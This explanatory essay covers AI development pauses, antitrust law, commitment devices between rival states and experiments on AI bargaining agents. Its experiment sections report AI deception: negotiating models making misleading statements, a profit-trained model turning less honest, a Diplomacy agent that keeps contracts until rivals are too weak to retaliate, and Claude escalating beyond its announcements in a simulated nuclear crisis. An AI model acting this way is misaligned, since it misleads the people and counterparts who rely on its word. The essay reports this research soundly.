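In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

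Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

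The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are riskier, and a formal pact is riskier still. Binding commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a pact more credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove the companies had made one.

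Companies already face such a claim. On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs allege that the leaders' public statements were part of an illegal agreement, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This is awkward for companies in a trust dilemma, because each needs to hear the others say "we will slow down if you do", which also looks like an offer to collude.

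AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request "a ruse". For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts, and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Many did want guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of its term. In February 2026, the Justice Department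 and the Federal Trade Commission asked for views on new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, and makes them void. It allows an exception if an agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it must and leaves enough competition in place. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. Constantin (2026) observes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a waiver from the American government but that Europe "has nobody to ask". The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but the guidance does not bind national courts.

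An agreement to hold back technology can be illegal in Europe even if the companies don't fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The comparison with an AI pause is imperfect, because that agreement made products dirtier and a pause would aim to make them safer. But the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's antitrust chief is unlikely to welcome a pause.

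A law requiring every developer to stop at a specified level of capability would solve most of this problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June that Congress would adopt it soon. Until then, honest AI could help companies that act alone. If a company's AI could prove to an independent auditor that the company had slowed down, competitors could see the result and make their own decisions without a contract. Regulators would still want to know whether the companies had arranged this among themselves.

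### Promises before a decisive advantage

A state has to make its promises believable without a court to enforce them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. If the rivals do not believe the assurance, they may attack before the United States gains the advantage.

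Suppose such a war would reduce each side's payoff by 2. The leader may be aggressive or restrained, and its rival does not know which. An aggressive leader would gain 5 by using its advantage against the rival, which would lose 10. A restrained leader would gain nothing by doing so.

The leader could try to prove its restraint by making a sacrifice that it can't recover. But a restrained leader would give up at most 2 to avoid war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 7, because it would also gain 5 later. An aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it. Scrapping weapons can still reassure a rival, because it reduces what the leader can do later.

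A leader ties its hands if it arranges to suffer a penalty only when it breaks its promise. It might, for instance, make a public pledge that would lose it allies and votes if broken. In the numerical example, a penalty of 5 is enough to deter even an aggressive leader from breaking its promise, so the rival does not need to know whether the leader is aggressive.

The prospect of a decisive advantage weakens this device in two ways, one of which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The more complete the advantage, the more an aggressive leader could gain by breaking its word, perhaps 50 instead of 5. The penalty also shrinks, because a dominant state needs allies and trade less. Its voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if breaking it benefits them.

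The other problem, called the type shift problem, is that intentions can change. An election may replace restrained leaders with aggressive ones, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. Suppose the rival is sure that today's leaders are restrained but thinks the penalty would not stop aggressive ones. War now would reduce the rival's payoff by 2, and waiting would reduce it by 10 if the leadership turned aggressive. The rival therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of that is above 20%. Honest AI does little to solve this problem because it can report only what today's leaders intend.

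Uncertainty about AI makes reassurance easier. If the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, it will tolerate a 40% chance that the leader would misuse that advantage. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the leader has to keep its promise only until then. Patell and Guest think restraint is much more feasible under these conditions than when the rival is certain the leader will gain the advantage.

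They also look for penalties that would not depend on voters or allies. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Because the United States could go on using the chips, the arrangement could last indefinitely. A state with a decisive advantage might take its chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. It is also difficult to decide how many chips to keep abroad, since enough to deter an aggressive leader may be more than any government would put at risk.

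Requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike could also help, because breaking a promise of restraint would then be harder and would cause more of an outcry. But lawmakers would have to word the rule carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI weapons, which could take an afternoon and involve no soldiers.

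### Removing the option to attack

With a foreclosure guarantee, the leader makes its own attack impossible instead of expensive. It might build AI systems that refuse to help with an attack, or weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself if it enters the rival's airspace. If the guarantee were perfect and the rival knew it, the leader's intentions would no longer matter.

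Nobody yet knows how to build an AI that always refuses a forbidden request. Even if the leader built one, anyone with access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) could cheaply train it to comply. The rival would also have to be sure that the leader had no secret AI without this restriction. And an AI that never helped with an attack might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

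A decisive advantage makes these gaps more serious, because the leader's AI could quickly design new weapons or a new AI. Patell and Guest consider having each AI refuse to build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. But making a rule survive many generations of AI would be even harder than making one system follow it. Developers also need to be able to correct an AI's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong, and this guarantee would prevent that.

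Honest AI would help most with checking whether the leader will keep its promise. A rival allowed to question the leader's AI could ask whether it would assist with an attack and whether it knew of any system that would. But the AI might be wrong about how it would behave under pressure, and it might not know about a system the leader had kept secret.

### Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

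A leader could help its rival stay close enough to resume the race, instead of limiting its own power. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states trying to build transformative AI, an advance that would bring great power to whoever makes it first. Ordinary discoveries along the way are also useful, but each state's research can cause accidents that harm both.

In their pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race begins again. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without spending anything on research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is trying out new designs.

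Paying the laggard to stop may work less well. If the leader pays in advance, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If it pays in instalments, its lead grows while the laggard does nothing, until the laggard is too far behind to race. The leader can then stop paying. A laggard that expects this will quit the pact just before it happens, so the leader will stop paying even earlier, and so on back to the start. Stafford and Trager find that payments can work when discoveries are slow but may fail when discoveries are fast and transformative AI is far away. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard can always resume the race from the same distance.

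Whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard prefers to take its chances in a race, and if it is three or more, the leader sees too little danger to share anything. If losing the race would do the laggard much less harm, the leader will not share however large its lead, because it too would have less to lose. But when ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal.

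Neither state needs perfect information. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the pact can still hold when transformative AI is far off or accidents are very harmful, because secret research is then not worth the expense and risk. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them one at a time on a fixed schedule. But after a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share. The laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the pact collapses. An honest AI with access to the leader's research could tell the laggard whether the leader had cheated or run out of discoveries.

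Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between countries with the weapons and countries without them, and the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. Security guarantees also mattered, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help became more likely to seek a bomb.

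The pact has a larger weakness when the prize is a decisive advantage. The model ends when one state reaches transformative AI, so it does not cover what the leader does afterwards, when it no longer fears a renewed race. The model also allows the laggard to race but not to attack. A laggard that feared for its survival might race or attack rather than help its rival win. Salib's warning that China will not accept permanent second place applies fully here.

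### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, since inspections of AI itself would expose too many secrets. Members would put digital marks in their military systems, run them on separate chips and networks, and make the systems' decisions easier to audit. They would supply military AI or security guarantees only to countries that followed the same rules.

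Governments have created such differences before, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack. The space rockets stayed above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell the two apart.

Companies might join such a cartel for money, since governments buy a lot of AI and could refuse to buy it from companies that stay out. American chemical companies accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because being shut out of regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. A cartel of AI companies would again be suspected of protecting its members from competition, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some rules could entrench the industry's leaders. The cartel would be easier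 to defend if governments wrote its rules into law.

The cartel is meant to make military build-ups easier to see, so that states have less reason to fear secret ones and can agree on limits later. It would not slow anyone down itself. A digital mark proves that a system is military, but an unmarked system could be military too. Inspectors could ask an honest AI what work it was doing, though its owner might have disguised the work as something harmless.

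Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would fail if a member could cheat undetected for long or gain a large advantage by cheating. They assume that neither the United States nor China will ever be far ahead. The cartel is therefore better suited to ordinary military competition than to a race for a decisive advantage.

### Could an AI bind its owner?

Leaders can change their minds, so a promise might be more reliable if someone else had to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a government that might shrink from retaliating can openly give the decision to a commander known to be eager for it. Rivals then believe a threat that they would not have believed from the government.

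The same method can make a promise believable. In the earlier two-period example, the decliner attacked because the riser could not commit to handing over at least 0.4 of tomorrow's prize. If the riser puts an AI in charge of its forces and tells it to hand over 0.4 and keep the peace, the decliner has no reason to attack, and the riser gets 0.6 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from war.

Tomorrow, however, the riser could get 0.7 by replacing the AI and fighting, which is only 0.1 more than it would get by leaving the AI in place. The AI therefore need not be impossible to remove. The riser will leave it in place if replacing it would take more than 0.1 in time, money and disruption. If the riser had a decisive advantage and could take the whole of tomorrow's prize without a fight, it would gain 0.4, so it would replace the AI unless doing so took more than that.

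Delegation also works only if the rival can see it. The economist Michael Katz pointed out in 1991 that an owner can secretly give an agent new instructions, so rivals have little reason to believe the instructions the owner announces. Honesty helps most here, because an AI that did not lie could tell the rival what its instructions were, though it could not promise that its owner would keep it in charge. The rival would also have to know that the AI was honest and was the one in charge.

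### Agents that read each other's code

If both sides delegate to computer programs, each program can base its behavior on the other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium in 2004. It can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

In the first delegation game, for example, each side could submit a program that chooses for it. The "matching" program keeps human control if the other side's program is identical, and otherwise delegates. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

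| | B submits "matching" | B submits "always delegate" | B submits "always keep control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submits "matching" | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| A submits "always delegate" | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| A submits "always keep control" | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If both sides submit "matching", neither gains by switching, because the other's program would detect the switch and delegate. "Matching" also never does worse than "always delegate", whatever the other side submits. So a side that distrusts its rival loses nothing by offering to cooperate this way, unlike with an ordinary promise.

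In 2014 Mihály Bárász and co-authors described a program that cooperates if it can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with it. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two such programs will find the proofs they need and cooperate, even if different people wrote them and their code does not match exactly.

The programs in these models can bind their owners because the owners can't change them after seeing what the other side submitted. Real AI systems run on computers that their owners control, and nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do. As with DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure, the rival also has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. An honest AI could describe its policy in words instead of showing its code. This might reveal fewer secrets,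 but the rival would have to trust that the AI is honest and understands itself.

### One AI with two owners

Two rivals could also build a single AI together and have it act for both. They would have to decide how much weight it gives each of them. If they have the same beliefs about the world, they can fix the weights at the start. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in 2017 that if their beliefs differ, an efficient AI has to give more weight over time to the rival whose beliefs predict events better. An AI is efficient in this sense if no other policy would look better to both rivals at the outset.

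Suppose A and B jointly own an AI that will allocate computing power worth 1 next year. A thinks there is an 80% chance that AI progress will be fast by then, and B thinks there is a 20% chance. If the AI splits the computing power equally, each gets 0.5. If it gives everything to A when progress is fast and everything to B when it is slow, each expects 0.8. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the speed of AI progress.

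The AI multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner assigned to what has happened. If the owners start with equal weights, one year of fast progress makes A's weight four times B's. After three such years, if the owners' predictions stay the same and do not depend on earlier results, A's weight is 64 times B's, and the AI has almost stopped serving B.

Different beliefs can therefore make joint ownership easier to agree on, because each owner expects to win the bet, but they also make it harder to sustain. B accepted the bet freely, but once B has lost, it would do better to shut the AI down or seize its computers. The commitment problem remains, but it now concerns ownership of the AI rather than the original promise. Since the evidence decides who gains influence, each owner also has a reason to tamper with the evidence the AI receives. An honest AI would report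 its evidence and current weights to both owners, which might prevent some disputes but would also show B exactly how little influence it had left.

### Binding threats

A device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose A submits its program first in the delegation game. The program delegates 60% of the time if B's program always keeps human control, and all of the time otherwise. B gets 1.2 on average by accepting these terms and 1 by refusing, so it accepts, and A gets 3.6 on average. If B submits a similar program at the same time, both programs always delegate and each side gets 1.

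Honesty makes such threats more effective. A rival might dismiss a government's threat to retaliate as a bluff, but not the same threat from an AI that controls the missiles and never bluffs. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions automatic retaliation as the ultimate way to make a threat credible and compares it to the "doomsday machine" imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Such a machine deters attacks only as long as nobody attacks by mistake and its sensors never raise a false alarm.

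The ability to make binding promises can also attract threats. A government that can't bind its successors has a good excuse for refusing to make a promise. If AI removed that excuse, rivals could try to force the government into commitments it would regret. Patell and Guest therefore want researchers to concentrate on devices suited to reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty, rather than ones that could enforce any promise.

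### Who would enforce a pact against delegation?

These devices are especially awkward for enforcing an agreement to keep people in charge. Suppose two governments promise not to let AI make military decisions, and each gives an AI the job of punishing the other if it cheats. If leaders can overrule the AI, a government that cheats may hope to talk them out of punishing it. If they can't, the AI is making a military decision, which the agreement forbids.

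The governments could limit how much power they hand over to an AI. If it only reported violations, its honesty would make the reports more useful, but people would still be responsible for punishment and could choose to do nothing. An AI that could switch off an agreed set of chips would make punishment more certain without controlling any weapons, although a false alarm could still do serious harm.

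Punishment can be automatic without AI. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let any participant start a 30-day clock by reporting a serious violation. United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends could not protect it with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started the clock in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Governments had to decide to start the process, but after that the sanctions returned by default. A similar rule in an AI pact could make cheating harder for governments to overlook, as long as the violator still needed something the others could take away.

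## What have experiments found?

Experiments on secrecy and openness use volunteers who play games for money and, more recently, AI agents that play for points, because researchers can't randomly assign governments to be secretive or open and count the wars that follow.

### People in the laboratory

In 1991 the economists Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher had pairs of volunteers divide a sum of money that was either large or small. Only one player in each pair knew the amount, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The other player faced much the same gamble as B in the final-offer game, since a demand that suits a large sum will fail if the sum is small. Pairs failed to agree more often in the games where, in theory, the gamble was worth taking.

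The political scientist Dustin Tingley tested the commitment problem in 2011. Paid volunteers repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. The prospect of further rounds led to more conflict, although it usually helps people cooperate. A player about to become weaker had more to lose from the change if the game was likely to continue.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes communication as one of the strongest aids to cooperation in social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. When people discuss such a game beforehand, they tend to promise to cooperate and then do so, even though nothing forces them to. Laboratory games played for small sums can show that a cause affects behavior in the predicted direction, but they can't show how many wars it explains.

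### Telling AI bargainers the truth

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of private information. Two copies of the same AI model bargained as buyer and seller, and the experiment was repeated with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one version, the agents learned only whether any price would benefit both, while in the other they learned exactly what the item was worth to each side. The experimenters supplied these facts, so the agents did not have to trust each other's word.

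Full disclosure often produced more deals, but sometimes very unequal ones. When two copies of GPT-5.1 could exchange up to four messages, they agreed in 70% of negotiations with the limited information and 93% with the full figures. On a scale from 0 (one side gets everything) to 1 (an equal split), the score of their agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24 with the full figures, equivalent to going from a 70–30 split to about 94–6.

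The final-offer game explains much of this. With a limit of two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. Fully informed GPT-5.1 sellers took 97% of the gains on average when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. Most models divided the gains more evenly in longer conversations. With six messages, full disclosure improved the combined score for agreement and balance for seven of the ten models.

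In another of the experiments, complete information led to fewer deals. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time, and a matched pair traded only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, but 64% when they knew every figure. With every figure known, sellers asked for more and buyers mostly offered less, because each could see how much the other could concede and still gain. This is the miscoordination in Clifton's list of causes.

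Most of the losses came in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain. In those markets, full disclosure reduced completed trades for nine of the ten models. A wide bargaining range means that good deals exist, but it also lets each side demand more, and these agents had no second chance to lower their demands. AI rivals can usually make another offer, so the bargaining results are a better guide to their behavior than the auction results. In a separate trading game, Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact figures to a mediator that proposed exchanges to both agents, and the results were close to the best possible. In the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better when they had less information.

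*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied what happens when agents must decide whether to believe each other, which the evidence above does not show. Five models haggled over groceries in pairs. Each pair had up to six rounds, and in each round both sides sent a message and named a price. Sometimes both sides knew the other's limit, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither did. Each model played 80 negotiations in each condition.

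The informed agents were not very honest. Another AI model rated their statements from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, and they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". Yet between 97.5% and 100% of negotiations ended in a deal, whatever the agents knew. The uninformed side usually got the better price. In about two-thirds of negotiations, it opened with a demand beyond the informed side's real limit, and the informed side gave way.

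This is only weak evidence that secrets and misleading talk do little harm, because the design made failure unlikely. The seller's minimum price for a kilogram of rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum was always between $2.10 and $3.00. A price of $2.10 therefore suited every possible pair, and the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite did not apply. Rivals who agree that a pact would benefit both might similarly reach one despite much misleading talk, but the experiment provides little evidence about rivals who are unsure whether it would.

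Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much profit as possible. It got better prices and became less honest, though nothing in the training rewarded deception. The trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared when they let it send only prices, so the advantage came largely from its messages. When they trained buyer and seller together, the two closed fewer deals than before. A company that trains its negotiating AI on results alone may therefore make it less truthful, unless it also trains for honesty.

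### Breaking agreements in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) is an older study but still among the most informative on broken promises. It studied agents playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and form alliances that no rule enforces. The agents, which were not language models, negotiated contracts about the next turn's moves by simulating how the game would go under each contract.

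When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate. The experimenters then added agents that accepted contracts and broke them whenever doing so benefited them. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Punishment changed this. Some agents stopped dealing with anyone who had broken a contract. Others went further and spent the rest of the game trying to reduce the offender's chances as well as improve their own. When these punishers were in the majority, they won more often than the contract-breakers.

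The last version is the most relevant to an AI race. The experimenters put one contract-breaker among six punishers and tuned it to choose the best moment for betrayal. It waited until it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate effectively. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. When it did break one, it did so late in the game, on average at turn 82 of 101 under one set of negotiating rules and turn 93 of 110 under the other, and it won more than half of those games. Across all games, its advantage over the punishers was under 2%, so punishment removed most of the reward for cheating, but it did not stop a player from betraying the others once it had a decisive advantage.

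A nearly perfect record was therefore poor evidence of what this agent would do once it was strong. If asked, an honest agent with the same rule would have had to admit that it would break a contract when the others could no longer punish it. That would have warned the others without stopping the agent from breaking the contract. Cheating is also much easier to catch in the game than it would be under an AI pact, because every player sees every move at the end of the turn. And the punishers punished cheating because the experimenters built them to, even though it reduced their own chances of winning when many others cheated.

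### Which arrangements make AI agents cooperate?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of sustaining cooperation between language models. Six models, each instructed to maximise its own points, played four social dilemmas against each other, making more than 50,000 decisions. Without any of these methods, the newer models almost always defected.

In some games, the same players met repeatedly and could see each other's last three moves. In others, players met new partners but could see their records. A third arrangement let players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public, which resembles program equilibrium. In a fourth, players could sign contracts that moved points between them depending on what each did. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects alone gets 3 points, and two players who both cooperate get 2 each. If a contract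 makes a lone defector give the other player 2 points, the defector keeps only 1.

The table gives the average payoff as a share of the gain from full cooperation, so 0% means everyone defects. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
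| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with records of their past partners' behaviour too | 23% | Not calculated |
| New partners, with their own records only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, cooperation is possible under all of these arrangements except the first, so the differences come from how the models play. Binding devices worked best at first, but repeated play did almost as well once weaker models had dropped out. More information about strangers did not help, though the difference between the two kinds of record was small compared with how much the results varied.

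This is the clearest test of the commitment problem among AI agents, because the temptation to defect stayed the same while the means of resisting it changed. But the software carried out every contract and mediator's plan automatically. The experiment shows that agents will often use a reliable enforcer if they have one, but rival states lack one. It also did not vary honesty, so it can't show whether truthful agents would have needed less enforcement.

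### When messages bind nobody

In other studies, AI agents could talk to each other, but their promises were not binding. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models played a repeated security dilemma, and the experimenters could read their public messages and private reasoning. Adding rivals raised the probability of war by about 16 percentage points. War also became more likely when the number of rounds was limited. The theory of repeated games predicts this, because nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round.

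In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between copies of four small models. In half of the games, each agent sent its opponent one sentence before every move. These messages raised the share of rounds with mutual cooperation by at least 25 percentage points in all four types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. Cheap talk therefore seems to increase cooperation even where each side has reason to lie.

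But much of the improvement may come from steadier play. Without messages, agents switched between their two actions 64% of the time, and two of the models mostly alternated, even in a game where cooperating was always better. With messages, switching fell to 19%. Governments do not change policy every round for no reason, so communication between them would have little of this instability to reduce.

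*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) found that communication strengthened whatever tendency an agent already had instead of making every agent more cooperative. When everyone shared the benefits of cooperation regardless of who contributed, communication also made agents easier to exploit. The benefits of an AI slowdown are shared in the same way, since a lower risk of disaster also helps the companies that keep racing.

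### Signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes 21 games in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers, over 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides publicly announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

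Actions matched announcements about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude's actions matched its announcements in 84% of cases at the lowest levels of escalation, 27% at middle levels and 40% at the highest. In nearly all the mismatches at middle and high levels, Claude acted more aggressively than it had announced. Sorting the cases by the action taken may explain some of this pattern, because an unusually aggressive action is more likely to exceed any announcement. Even so, a rival that had learned to trust Claude at low levels of escalation would have been badly misled once the stakes rose.

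In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents treated these signals as credible and escalated, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models. This fits the bargaining theory, in which a side that reveals low resolve gets worse terms. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, but only because the simulation randomly replaced some choices with more extreme ones, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts.

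Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Some models planned to exploit this, for example by letting the opponent think they were more reckless than they were. A truthful AI might prevent some retaliation by telling the other side that it was an accident, if the other side had reason to believe the AI.

Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude that treated each other's threats as credible used nuclear weapons and finished their game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 showed a similar level of trust but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference could have many causes.

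The study tests whether models' signals are reliable, but not whether honesty prevents war, since no version of the game required honest announcements. The scenarios also pushed the models towards confrontation. Some included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Unlike the models, real leaders have advisers, voters and a fear of dying. Newer models have also overtaken the three that played.

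### The missing experiment

A few experiments simulate AI races directly. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), agents based on seven models played companies that could develop AI slowly and safely or move faster and risk losing their final reward. Before interpreting the results, the researchers checked whether the models understood the game. Some could repeat the rules but lost track of the state of play or miscalculated their expected payoffs, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later choices. An agent that races in such an experiment may therefore have made a mistake rather than responded to competition.

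No published experiment seems to have compared honest with dishonest AI advisers in a race to delegate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as open the broader question of whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

Such a test could use the two delegation games. Pairs of people would decide whether to keep control or delegate, each with an AI adviser that had access to its owner's plans and could communicate with the other player. In some pairs, both players would know that the advisers could not lie. In others, the advisers could say whatever helped their owners. If the theory is right, honest advisers should increase restraint in the trust dilemma but make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played once. If restraint also rose in the prisoner's dilemma, the most likely reason would be that people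 often keep their promises, as other experiments have found.
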